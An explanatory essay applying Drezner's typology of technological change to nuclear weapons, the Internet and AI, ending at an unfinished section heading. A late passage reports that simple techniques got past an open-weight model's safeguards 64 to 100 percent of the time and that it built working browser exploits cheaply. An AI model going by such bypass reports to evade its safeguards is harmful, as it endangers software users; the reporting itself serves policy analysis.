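# Drezner's typology of technological change and its predictions for AI and power among states

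## What Drezner's article set out to explain

Drezner's typology of technological change is a scheme in international relations for predicting how a new technology will affect the balance of power among states. It sorts technologies by how much a country must spend before it can use them at all and by how much use private business can make of them. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist and the academic dean of the Fletcher School at Tufts University, uses these two features to predict how fast a technology will spread between countries and how long the lead it gives will last.

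The typology comes from Drezner (2019), *Technological change and international relations*, an article in the June 2019 issue of the journal *International Relations*. Ken Booth and William Bain guest-edited the issue, which marked a century of the academic study of international relations. *Continuity and change in international relations 1919–2019* (2019), an early piece in the issue, discusses the attempt by the victors of the First World War to abolish war and build institutions for a more just order. Drezner's article covers technology. Its two main examples are nuclear weapons and the Internet, and it mentions artificial intelligence only in passing.

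Much writing on world politics treats technology as an outside shock. An invention emerges for scientific or market reasons and then changes the distribution of power, meaning how military and economic capabilities are divided among states. In military accounts, a new weapon favors attackers or defenders, which makes governments more or less willing to fight. In economic accounts, the invention creates a leading sector, a new and fast-growing industry, and the country that dominates it gains the strongest economy. That country may eventually become a hegemon, a state far enough ahead in wealth and arms to set the rules for the others.

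Economists use a related concept, the general-purpose technology (GPT), for a technology such as electricity that keeps improving, is used almost everywhere and leads to complementary inventions. Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, has argued that the diffusion of GPTs matters more than command of a leading sector. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology across the sectors of one economy, whereas Drezner's predictions concern its spread from the leading country to others.

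Drezner objects to the outside-shock view for two reasons. First, world politics also affects the pace of technological change, so the shock does not come entirely from outside. Second, technologies differ in what they cost, who pays for them and who gains or loses from them, so technological change has no single effect on states. Drezner returned to the role of politics six years later in a set of reviews, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), where he called Ding's argument persuasive but "devoid of politics".

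### Why the distribution of power should affect invention

Drezner expects innovation to be fastest in a world of several strong states that compete but feel reasonably safe. He expects it to be slower under a single dominant state or among many small, threatened states. He reasons that a state needs both a motive to innovate and the means to do so.

Several large rivals, each confident of surviving long enough to see a return, have both the reason and the means to develop new technology. A hegemon has the means but no competitor close enough to make standing still dangerous. States far below it also have little reason to try, because they can't close the gap within any period a government cares about. Small states under threat badly want better tools, but research yields results late, if at all, and a ruler who may soon lose the capital spends the money on soldiers. Their small treasuries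 also make it hard to meet large fixed costs, which are whatever a country must spend before it can use a technology at all, regardless of how much it then uses it. Drezner counts organizational and societal costs here as well as material ones.

The part about small threatened states is the shakier one. The Renaissance began among the quarreling city-states of northern Italy, and historians often name the Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BC, as the most innovative in Chinese history. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, mention both cases and draw on the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, whose theory of "creative insecurity" holds that governments back new technology when they fear foreign threats more than domestic ones. Taylor and Drezner may disagree less than they seem to, since fear of falling behind is not the same as fear of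 extinction. But the claim is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance where one turns into the other.

A leading state also tends to slow down for domestic reasons. The historian Donald Cardwell observed in 1972 that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period", a regularity now called Cardwell's Law. The economic historian Joel Mokyr explains it through vested interests. A new technique destroys the value of equipment and skills tied to the old one. Their owners cannot compete with the better technique in the market, so they turn to the government for import restrictions, monopolies or prohibitive safety standards. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

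Cardwell added that another nation had always taken over whenever the leader slowed. That can only happen if another nation is able to take the lead, which is a further reason to expect more technological progress from several rivals than from one hegemon. A hegemon's government also runs the least risk in protecting its industries, which have the most to lose from change.

### Paying for prestige

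Prestige, like security, is a political reason for states to fund a technology, and the American moon landings are the standard example. The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated that Apollo took 2.2 percent of US federal spending in its peak year, 1966, while the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, took 1 percent in its own peak year. Each program took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product in those peak years. In 2008 dollars, Apollo cost about $98 billion in total and the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion.

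Prestige can help explain why a government would spend so much to put people on the Moon. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, Barnhart (2022) writes that a state has prestige when everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admirable quality. An achievement that brings prestige has to be exclusive, because a feat that many can repeat impresses nobody. It also has to be conspicuous and understandable to laypeople, which rules out most advances that experts admire. None of this is necessary in an arms race, where a secret weapon can still protect its owner. The Manhattan Project was kept secret even from most of the Congress that paid for it, whereas Apollo had to be public to serve its purpose.

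According to Barnhart, historians widely agree that prestige drove Soviet space policy and pushed American leaders to respond, at a cost of more than 4 percent of the federal budget at the height of the race. That figure is larger than the 2.2 percent because it covers spending on space and technology generally. The timing of Apollo fits this account, since Congress agreed to fund the program in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. Preeminence in space was also among the program's official goals. The Congressional Research Service puts more weight on threat, noting that Americans feared Soviet control of outer space. The two motives are hard to separate in the Cold War, but fear of military control of space does not alone explain why the United States chose to respond with a crewed Moon landing.

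### Two centuries of technology adoption

The most ambitious statistical test of the link between power and technology is by Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton University, and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, who was a data journalist at *The Economist*. They asked why, in some periods, many countries quickly take up many technologies at the same time. Their answer is that this happens when power is less concentrated.

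They first set out the mechanism in a formal model. A government chooses a level of support, s, for a new technology, between 0 and 1. Established firms offer the government money or votes to withhold support, and consumers offer the same to encourage it. With probability p, the country then falls into a dispute with another, whose strength lies between −γ and γ. The weaker country backs down if the two are badly mismatched, but if they are close in strength, both escalate, and the strength that comes from new technology can decide the outcome. The ratio τ = p/γ measures how competitive the system is. It rises when disputes become more likely or when possible opponents become more equal.

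Government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses, so the model's equilibrium is the level of support that maximizes

3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s),

where V is the expected payoff from disputes, g_f is how firms fare under the new technology and g_c how consumers do. A higher τ makes each extra unit of support worth more in V and leaves the other two terms alone, so support goes up. Firms that dislike the technology still lobby against it, but less hard, because they too would lose from a defeat.

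For their test, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, from railroads and telegrams to cellphones and cash machines, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person. They dropped a technology once its heaviest user began to abandon it, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone had spread would not count as technologically behind. They measured the concentration of power with a standard index built from each state's share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if a single state holds all the resources.

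Across 82,567 observations, the coefficient on concentration was −0.336, with a standard error of 0.029. A fall in the concentration index from 0.28 to 0.24, about one standard deviation, is associated with a rise of nearly a third in the average rate of adoption, from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. Collapsing the data into 188 yearly world averages gave almost the same coefficient, −0.352.

Causation could run backward, since states that adopt technology become powerful. Milner and Solstad used Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series helps predict another beyond what the other's own past predicts. Past changes in concentration helped predict adoption, but not the reverse. This establishes an order in time but, as they note, does not prove causation. Another concern is overlap, since the index includes steel and energy while the list of technologies includes steelmaking processes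 and electricity. In Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix*, removing steel and energy from the index made the coefficient slightly larger in magnitude, at −0.382. Removing communication technologies from the list shrank it to −0.209, so the size of the effect, but not its direction, depends a good deal on which technologies are counted.

Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railroads for more than a quarter of a century when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Some opponents had warned that trains might spread cholera. Swedish politicians already knew that railroads could carry troops, but the war made defense urgent, and parliament soon approved large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railroads to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railroads were taking almost 15 percent of government revenue.

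This evidence supports Drezner's expectation that technology moves more slowly when a few states hold most of the power. It does not support his expectation about small threatened states and, if anything, suggests the opposite. Sweden was a lesser power that built railroads because it felt unsafe, and the appendix shows faster adoption in years with more military disputes worldwide. The data also don't include a period when power was spread among many small, equal states, since the index never fell below 0.22.

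The larger gap is that Drezner's argument concerns innovation, while Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of technologies already invented, mostly elsewhere. They found no link between concentration and the pace at which the twenty technologies were first invented. Adoption matters most for most countries, because foreign technology accounts for around 90 percent or more of their technology-based productivity growth. The evidence is much thinner for the few states at the frontier. Milner and Solstad say their theory may apply less well to missile guidance and to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make chipmaking equipment, because a few leading states can agree to withhold these from others that want them.

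### Technologies that differ in kind

Averaging twenty technologies together also hides the differences between them, which are the basis of Drezner's other objection. In Drezner's account, every technological change redistributes income and disrupts societies. It creates winners and losers, changes what they want from their governments, and gives them openings to build new norms and organizations. How it does so depends on the nature of the technology and on how far the public sector drives it.

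The Congressional Research Service comparison covers the Manhattan Project, Apollo, and American research on energy technology after the oil crisis of 1973. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent about $7 billion a year on energy research in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's yearly average, and by 2008 the total had reached $118 billion. Observers have generally judged the energy programs of the 1970s less successful than the other two. One reason was that energy research had several goals, which sometimes conflicted. Another was that the government itself wanted the bomb and the moon rocket and could declare the job done when they worked, while new energy technologies had to find private buyers, which public money could not guarantee.

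Drezner classifies technologies by their private-sector opportunity and their fixed costs. Each can be high or low, which gives four types of technology.

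## The four kinds of technology and what each predicts

A technology's private-sector opportunity is the money that firms can make by selling it or putting it to work. Airlines all over the world buy passenger jets, while only governments buy nuclear warheads. Together with fixed costs, this feature gives Drezner's grid:

| | High fixed costs | Low fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Large private-sector opportunity | Strategic tech (civilian aircraft, 5G): many firms want the business, but few can sell enough to recover the cost. | General purpose tech (the Internet, drones): many firms can afford it, and they profit by spreading it. |
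| Little private-sector opportunity | Prestige tech (nuclear weapons, crewed spaceflight): only governments will pay, and few of them can. | Public tech (vaccines): most countries can afford it, but firms have little reason to supply it. |

Drezner uses "general purpose tech" more loosely than economists use "general purpose technology" (GPT). He includes drones because they are cheap and sell well, although they haven't transformed most industries as electricity did.

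### How fixed costs limit the number of producers

High fixed costs create increasing returns, meaning that each unit gets cheaper as a producer makes more of them. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of making one more unit and Q the number of units, the average cost of a unit is

F/Q + c.

A hypothetical product has a fixed cost of $10 billion and costs another $1 per unit to make. A producer that sells a billion units has a fixed cost of $10 per unit, for a total of $11. A producer that sells 50 million has a fixed cost of $200 per unit, for a total of $201. At a price of $20, the large producer earns $9 billion and the small one loses about $9 billion.

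Few countries have enough buyers at home to support production on the larger scale, so firms need exports. Latecomers struggle to get them because the leader already has the foreign customers. A government that still wants a domestic producer must cover its losses with subsidies, guaranteed orders or protection from imports. It will usually back a single firm, a national champion, because two firms would split the sales and both would have higher average costs. European governments did this in civilian aircraft when they lent Airbus money to compete with Boeing.

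With a fixed cost of only $10 million, the same two producers would have average costs of $1.01 and $1.20. The smaller producer could survive by offering slightly better service or a location closer to its customers, and no government would need to choose a national champion.

Private-sector opportunity affects the formula through Q. Prestige tech has a large F and a small Q, because hardly anyone outside government wants the product. Apollo cost $98 billion for six Moon landings, or about $16 billion each, and had no private customers to lower the average. Public tech has a small F, but firms can't charge enough to make spreading it worthwhile, so it spreads only as fast as governments, charities or international organizations pay for it.

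### Speed and leveling

Drezner predicts that general purpose tech will spread fastest between countries and prestige tech slowest. He also expects every major innovation to strengthen its users at first. Over time, general purpose tech should do more to narrow the power gaps between leading and lagging states. Strategic tech and public tech fall in between, but the predictions don't specify which of them spreads faster.

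Early users gain because their rivals lack the technology. If it is cheap and firms are eager to sell it, the rivals soon have it too. If it is expensive and has no market, the early users can keep their lead for decades.

Patents and export restrictions slow the spread of all four kinds of technology. A patent lets an inventor exclude others from an invention, usually for twenty years, so followers must buy a license, find another method or wait. An export restriction stops firms from selling a technology, or the parts and know-how behind it, to certain countries. Both raise followers' fixed costs but not the leader's.

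Controls rarely delay the spread of a technology for long. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), a survey of new technologies, concludes that export controls can prolong a monopoly but not indefinitely. In 1946, Congress barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons research even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain tested its own bomb six years later. Controls are more likely to work on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. According to the same review, this material, rather than knowledge, is the bottleneck for a new nuclear state.

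### Nuclear weapons

Drezner looks at how his two main examples, nuclear weapons and the Internet, affected power, states' interests, and norms (shared rules about what states may do).

Nuclear weapons first strengthened the United States, the only state that had them until the Soviet test of 1949. They then separated a small group of states from the rest. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Drezner cites beside the grid, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that nuclear weapons traditionally widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Eight decades after the first test, only nine states have them. Russia and the United States hold around 83 percent of the usable warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

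Nuclear weapons also changed what their owners wanted. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, neither could gain from a war between them. Both also had reason to keep the weapons away from third countries. These shared interests led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and the recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. A norm against using the weapons also developed, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Drezner was surprised that the most destructive weapon ever built had led bitter rivals to cooperate.

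Much of that cooperation has broken down since the article appeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that a single regional issue also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. SIPRI (2026) says in its yearbook summary that the framework for strategic nuclear arms control has collapsed.

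Restraint in using nuclear weapons has lasted better. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India attacked bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation. The spread of nuclear weapons has also remained slow, and no new state has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006.

### The Internet

The Internet also began as a government project. The US Defense Department's ARPANET linked its first computers in 1969, and private firms took the lead in the 1990s. Joining cost most countries fairly little, because they already had telephone lines and could buy computers.

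The United States gained first. Its companies ran many of the most popular services, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that its intelligence agencies could collect data from them. Other states then caught up in some respects, as the leveling prediction suggests. China built Internet companies on the scale of the American ones. North Korea was too poor to threaten a distant bank with conventional forces, but in 2016, hackers whom the US government linked to it stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment orders over a banking network.

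Governments' interests diverged as the Internet spread. American officials in the 1990s thought an open Internet would be good for trade and democracy. The Chinese and Russian governments came to see it as a threat to their hold on power, and they demanded the right to control it within their borders. Governments struggled to write common rules, and a United Nations expert group broke up in 2017 without agreeing on how international law applies to cyber operations. A later group agreed on a report in 2021, but SIPRI now counts cyber operations among the methods routinely used in armed conflict. Drezner too was surprised that a network for communication and trade had become a source of conflict.

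One explanation, based on the grid, is that the nine governments with nuclear weapons know who the others are and can watch one another's missile sites by satellite, so they can more easily check whether a rival is keeping a promise. By contrast, thousands of groups can carry out cyber operations, and victims often can't prove who attacked them.

But the two technologies also differ in how much damage they do, which isn't one of the features in the grid. A nuclear war could destroy a country, while victims of most cyberattacks lose money and time. Rivals may cooperate over nuclear weapons simply because the alternative is so much worse, and two cases aren't enough to tell whether this explanation or the grid's is right.

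### Two features that change together

The choice of cases causes a similar problem for the predictions about speed. Nuclear weapons have high fixed costs and little civilian use, while the Internet has low fixed costs and wide civilian use, so they sit at opposite corners of the grid. Comparing them shows only the combined effect of low fixed costs and a large private market on how fast a technology spreads, and one of the two might have had no effect. Separating the two effects requires a technology from another corner, such as civilian aircraft, which have high fixed costs and a large private market.

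In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimated how many years after its invention each of 31 technologies reached each of 139 countries. They kept only the estimates that were plausible and precise. The average lag was 41 years. Differences between technologies on their own accounted for 58 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 28 percent. This supports Drezner's basic claim that the kind of technology matters.

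The Internet took 6 years on average and passenger aviation 28. Both have large private markets, so the difference could come from aviation's higher fixed costs. It could also come from aviation's age. The study dates aviation to 1903 and the Internet to 1983, and the time technologies take to spread generally falls by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. Over eighty years, that trend would cut aviation's 28 years to about 12, so age could explain most of the gap but probably not all of it.

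Mobile networks fit the scheme less well. Drezner lists 5G as strategic tech, which should spread more slowly than general purpose tech. But its predecessor, 4G, reached countries after an average of two years, the shortest lag of any technology in the study.

### Using a technology and making it

Drezner defines fixed costs by what a country must spend before it can *use* a technology, but the fixed costs that create national champions fall on the makers. A country can have 4G without being able to build it, because its phone companies can buy the equipment from one of a few suppliers, such as Huawei, Ericsson or Nokia, and its citizens can buy phones from abroad. Similarly, dozens of countries have airlines, but very few can develop a large passenger jet. The difference hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because nobody sells them and a state that wants its own has to make them.

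Vaccines are a poor fit for public tech for the same reason. Fixed costs are low for a country that buys or receives doses, since it needs little more than refrigerators and trained staff, but developing vaccines requires laboratories, clinical trials and licensed factories. The private market can also be large. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from Covid-19 vaccines. Drezner wrote before the pandemic, when vaccines looked more like a neglected public service.

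Fair Observer, an online magazine, reports on an index in which four indicators, including vaccine research, account for most of the geopolitical leverage in biotechnology. The weights reflect the compilers' judgment, so this is weak evidence. But governments of countries with vaccine factories had a say in who got the first doses in 2021, so for them vaccines were closer to strategic tech.

The Internet also has low costs for users and high costs for some producers. Anyone can open a website, but a search engine for a billion people needs data centers that cost billions of dollars. Each additional user costs very little to serve, so the average cost falls with size, as it does in the aircraft industry. Large social networks have a further advantage, because people want to join the one their friends already use. Srivastava (2023), in *Algorithmic Governance and the International Politics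 of Big Tech*, describes how Facebook, Google and Amazon amassed global power through algorithms that classify faces, speech and other data. The Internet thus spread quickly to users but produced only a few dominant firms, most of them American or Chinese.

Use has also evened out less across countries than the speed of adoption might suggest. Fink and colleagues estimated that once developing economies have a technology, they use it on average about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. For the Internet, the figure is about 44 percent. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones tended to have wider gaps in use.

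The figure for 4G is 135 percent, which would mean that developing economies had overtaken the advanced ones, but the underlying data count people who live within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. All of these figures measure gaps between rich and poor countries, which could stay wide even if a single strong challenger caught up with the leader.

### Poor states and expensive weapons

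Some small economies have built nuclear weapons, even though the high fixed costs of prestige tech should have kept them out. *Bombs and Dollars*, a 2017 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk by Joshua Pollack, the editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, compares the ten countries known or believed to have built nuclear weapons. It lists each country's total output, in 1990 dollars, in the year when it first tested a device or could have done so.

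The United States had an output of $1.6 trillion in 1945. China had $450 billion in 1964 and India $500 billion in 1974, the years of their first nuclear tests. Both were very poor per person, but each had a larger economy than Britain or France had at its first test. Total output matters more than output per person when a project has a fixed cost, so China and India are not really exceptions to Drezner's scheme. North Korea, with $25 billion in 2006, and Israel, with $17 billion in 1967, are much harder to explain. A project as expensive as the Manhattan Project would have taken most of Israel's output for a year. Pollack concludes that resources are not the key factor in which states get the bomb.

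Part of the answer is that nuclear weapons became cheaper for later adopters because, as Horowitz points out, information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. A state can also pay for a nuclear program gradually. A technology's fixed costs can therefore change over time, and a latecomer may face far lower ones than the pioneer did.

Cheaper nuclear bombs make it more puzzling that only ten countries have built them. According to Horowitz, many states that could have built them chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead. Drezner's prediction that prestige tech would spread least has come true for nuclear weapons, but alliances seem to explain a good part of what his scheme attributes to cost.

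Horowitz also separates the financial cost of a military innovation from the organizational change it requires, while Drezner counts both as fixed costs. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganization. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to change how it works to adopt it. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA never did. Combining money and reorganization on a single scale from low to high makes it unclear where suicide bombing belongs.

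An expensive technology can even help a challenger. The dreadnought, a heavily armed type of battleship that Britain introduced in 1906, was expensive and had no civilian use. Horowitz argues that it still helped Germany gain on Britain, after lagging at first, because Germany had no large fleet of older ships to replace.

Weaker states can also narrow a gap without adopting the leader's technology. Most countries can't match American aircraft carriers, which require both money and organization, so they have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles that could sink carriers. Drones give them another cheap option. Basis Point Insight's *The Three Technologies Disrupting the Global Order* (2025), an opinion article, argues that new technologies are eroding the advantage of countries that can afford a $13 billion carrier or a $100 million F-35 fighter. SIPRI lists drone swarms among the weapons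 now in routine use. Drezner expected general purpose tech to have this leveling effect, which can reduce the value of a carrier fleet.

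## Where artificial intelligence fits in the scheme

In 2019 Drezner wrote only that artificial intelligence "could eventually fall under" general purpose tech, the category for technologies with low fixed costs and a large private market, and cited an article by Horowitz in a note. Published applications of the full grid to AI are hard to find, so the placement below is inferred from Drezner's definitions. He might draw some of the boundaries differently.

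### Horowitz's conditions for a fast spread

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any weapon. The same kind of algorithm can tag vacation photos or pick out objects in drone footage, as the US military's Project Maven set out to do. He argues that how fast military uses of AI spread between countries depends largely on whether they grow out of commercial products and on how much the hardware costs. These two factors are close to Drezner's two features.

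If military uses of AI grow out of commercial products, foreign firms will copy whatever sells, and their governments can then draw on those firms. Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers. A country that moved first would not stay ahead for long. Armies with systems of similar quality might then compete by buying more of them. The contest would resemble the rivalry among half a dozen industrial countries over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century more than the race to the Moon between two governments.

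This might not happen if the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. No company needs an algorithm that coordinates a battle at machine speed, so a rival would have to steal one or invent its own. In that case, Horowitz expected power to shift among the United States, China and Russia, with little narrowing of the gap between them and other states.

The need for computing power could also slow the spread of AI. If training an advanced system costs more than companies in most countries can pay, those countries will get it only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. A trained system, however, is easy to copy because it is software, and running it takes much less hardware than training it.

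Two years later, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leaned further toward predicting a fast spread, because computing power was getting cheaper, universities were training more AI researchers, and knowing that a rival's algorithm works helps others build their own. He made an exception for artificial general intelligence, a system that could work in many domains and write other algorithms, because its first owner would gain a substantial advantage. Both of his pieces are about narrow AI, systems that do one thing, such as play Go. Today's leading models write software, analyze companies' finances and find security holes, so they already fall somewhere between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence.

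### What each category would predict

If AI is general purpose tech, firms in many countries should be able to build it. The leading country would gain first and then lose much of its advantage, although Ding and the political scientist Allan Dafoe dispute this leveling effect in *Engines of Power*. Export restrictions would delay other countries only briefly, and no government would need a national champion. If the Internet is a guide, governments would also struggle to agree on common rules.

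If AI is strategic tech, only a few firms with customers around the world could recover their costs. Most countries would buy from those firms and worry about depending on them. Governments would subsidize producers at home, and the leading countries would restrict sales to rivals. Power gaps between countries would narrow more slowly, because a country that buys a technology can use it but doesn't earn the profits or control the supply.

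Both descriptions fit part of what people call AI. A chip factory and a chatbot have very different costs, and they land in different cells:

| Layer of AI | Fixed costs | Private-sector opportunity | Drezner's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and data centers | High | Large | Strategic tech |
| Training of frontier models | High at the frontier, falling fast behind it | Large | Strategic tech |
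| Running open-weight models | Low | Large | General purpose tech |
| Most applications | Low in money, sometimes high in reorganization | Large | Mostly general purpose tech |
| Purely military systems | High | Little | Prestige tech |

### Chips and data centers

A factory for the most advanced chips costs around $20 billion, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines it needs. Buying 100,000 AI chips for a data center, at roughly $30,000 each, costs about $3 billion, not including the building or electricity.

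Most AI funding in the United States is private. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts private AI investment in the country at more than $109 billion in 2024. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025.

The hardware is also concentrated in very few countries. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters as of May 2025 and China had 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. Other countries can rent computing power over the Internet, much as they fly in jets they can't build. This layer of AI fits Drezner's category of strategic tech most clearly.

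### Training frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The cost of training one depends heavily on the number of arithmetic operations, which companies seldom disclose. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

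A rough calculation turns this into money. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The run would then take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds

of work by one chip, or about 70 million hours. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to about $140 million, not much more than the price of one F-35 fighter. Dozens of governments and hundreds of companies could afford it.

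The calculation covers only the successful run. A laboratory also pays for researchers, data and many experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the first commenter took the figure as bad news for agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

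The cost of matching any particular model also falls quickly after its release. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, estimated in an older forecast that better algorithms and hardware cut the cost of training a model of a given capability by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about four each year. At that rate, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost $35 million in a year and $140,000 in five.

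The same forecast suggests that rising costs at the frontier may leave only a few developers there, even as the capabilities spread rapidly. Fixed costs are therefore high or low depending on what a country wants. It can build last year's best model fairly cheaply, and the price keeps dropping, but if it wants this year's best, it has to keep paying for the experiments that will produce next year's.

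At this pace, a developer that trails by three months saves only about 30 percent on training, and one seven months behind saves about 55 percent. A close follower therefore needs nearly the same resources as the leader, unless it finds a shortcut. Few countries have had such followers. In 2024, by Segal's count, American organizations produced 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three.

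Segal warns that if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors, the leaders could pull away and the middle powers might never catch up. AI would then be closer to Horowitz's exception than to anything in Drezner's grid. In the grid, early users keep their lead because others can't pay for the technology, not because the technology helps them extend it.

### Open-weight models

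Anyone can download an open-weight model instead of training their own, so the relevant fixed cost is the cost of running it. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 3,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least 22 chips, which cost about $660,000. A government or a large company can easily afford that, but it is far too expensive for a household.

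The downloadable models are also close to the best ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as each open-weight model on a common index to when the open-weight model was released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

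Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its index since January 2026, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

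These delays are short by the standards of world politics. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States. But AI improves so fast that a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI equates the four-month gap it reports with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released to the public. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had similarly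 strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed the model and rated it highly for cyber capability. The episode closely fits the prediction for general purpose tech, since the first user gained a real advantage but lost its monopoly within half a year.

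In this case, access spread. A country that downloads GLM-5.3 can run and modify it without being able to build the next version. Nobody can take back the copies that people already have, but a country that relies on them still depends on a handful of companies, mostly Chinese, to keep publishing new models. If those companies stopped, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models would grow by a day every day, as it did for Kimi in November. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore measures how far behind anyone with enough chips can be, not how long Brazil or Nigeria would need to train such a model from scratch. Few if any countries outside the United States and China seem close to training one.

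### Applications

Most users don't need even 22 chips, because they can pay for a model by the amount of text it reads and writes. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $10 for each million that it writes, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At these rates, having the model read a 100,000-word book costs less than 30 cents. A firm that builds a translation service or a legal assistant on top of such a model has low fixed costs and can sell to customers anywhere.

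Some military uses are just as cheap. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Even a very poor government or a criminal gang can afford that. Defenders can use the same model to check their own software, so it isn't obvious which side gains more. Either way, a small country now has a tool that only a few organizations had at the start of the year.

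But Drezner counts organizational costs as fixed costs, and these can be high even when the software is nearly free. Horowitz notes that Project Maven was easy for the US military to adopt because it helped analysts do their existing jobs. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder to adopt, since they threaten the standing of the fighter pilots who dominate the Air Force. The US Navy's X-47B prototype could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without a pilot, but the Navy chose to buy a refueling drone that supports crewed aircraft instead of an armed drone based on the X-47B.

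The leading power may face the highest costs of this kind. Britain's Royal Navy, the world leader in battleships, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to find targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Similarly, an application like drone swarms could be strategic tech for the United States but general purpose tech for a country with no fighter pilots who might object. Drezner's grid can't show this difference because it has one place for each technology.

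### Signs of strategic tech

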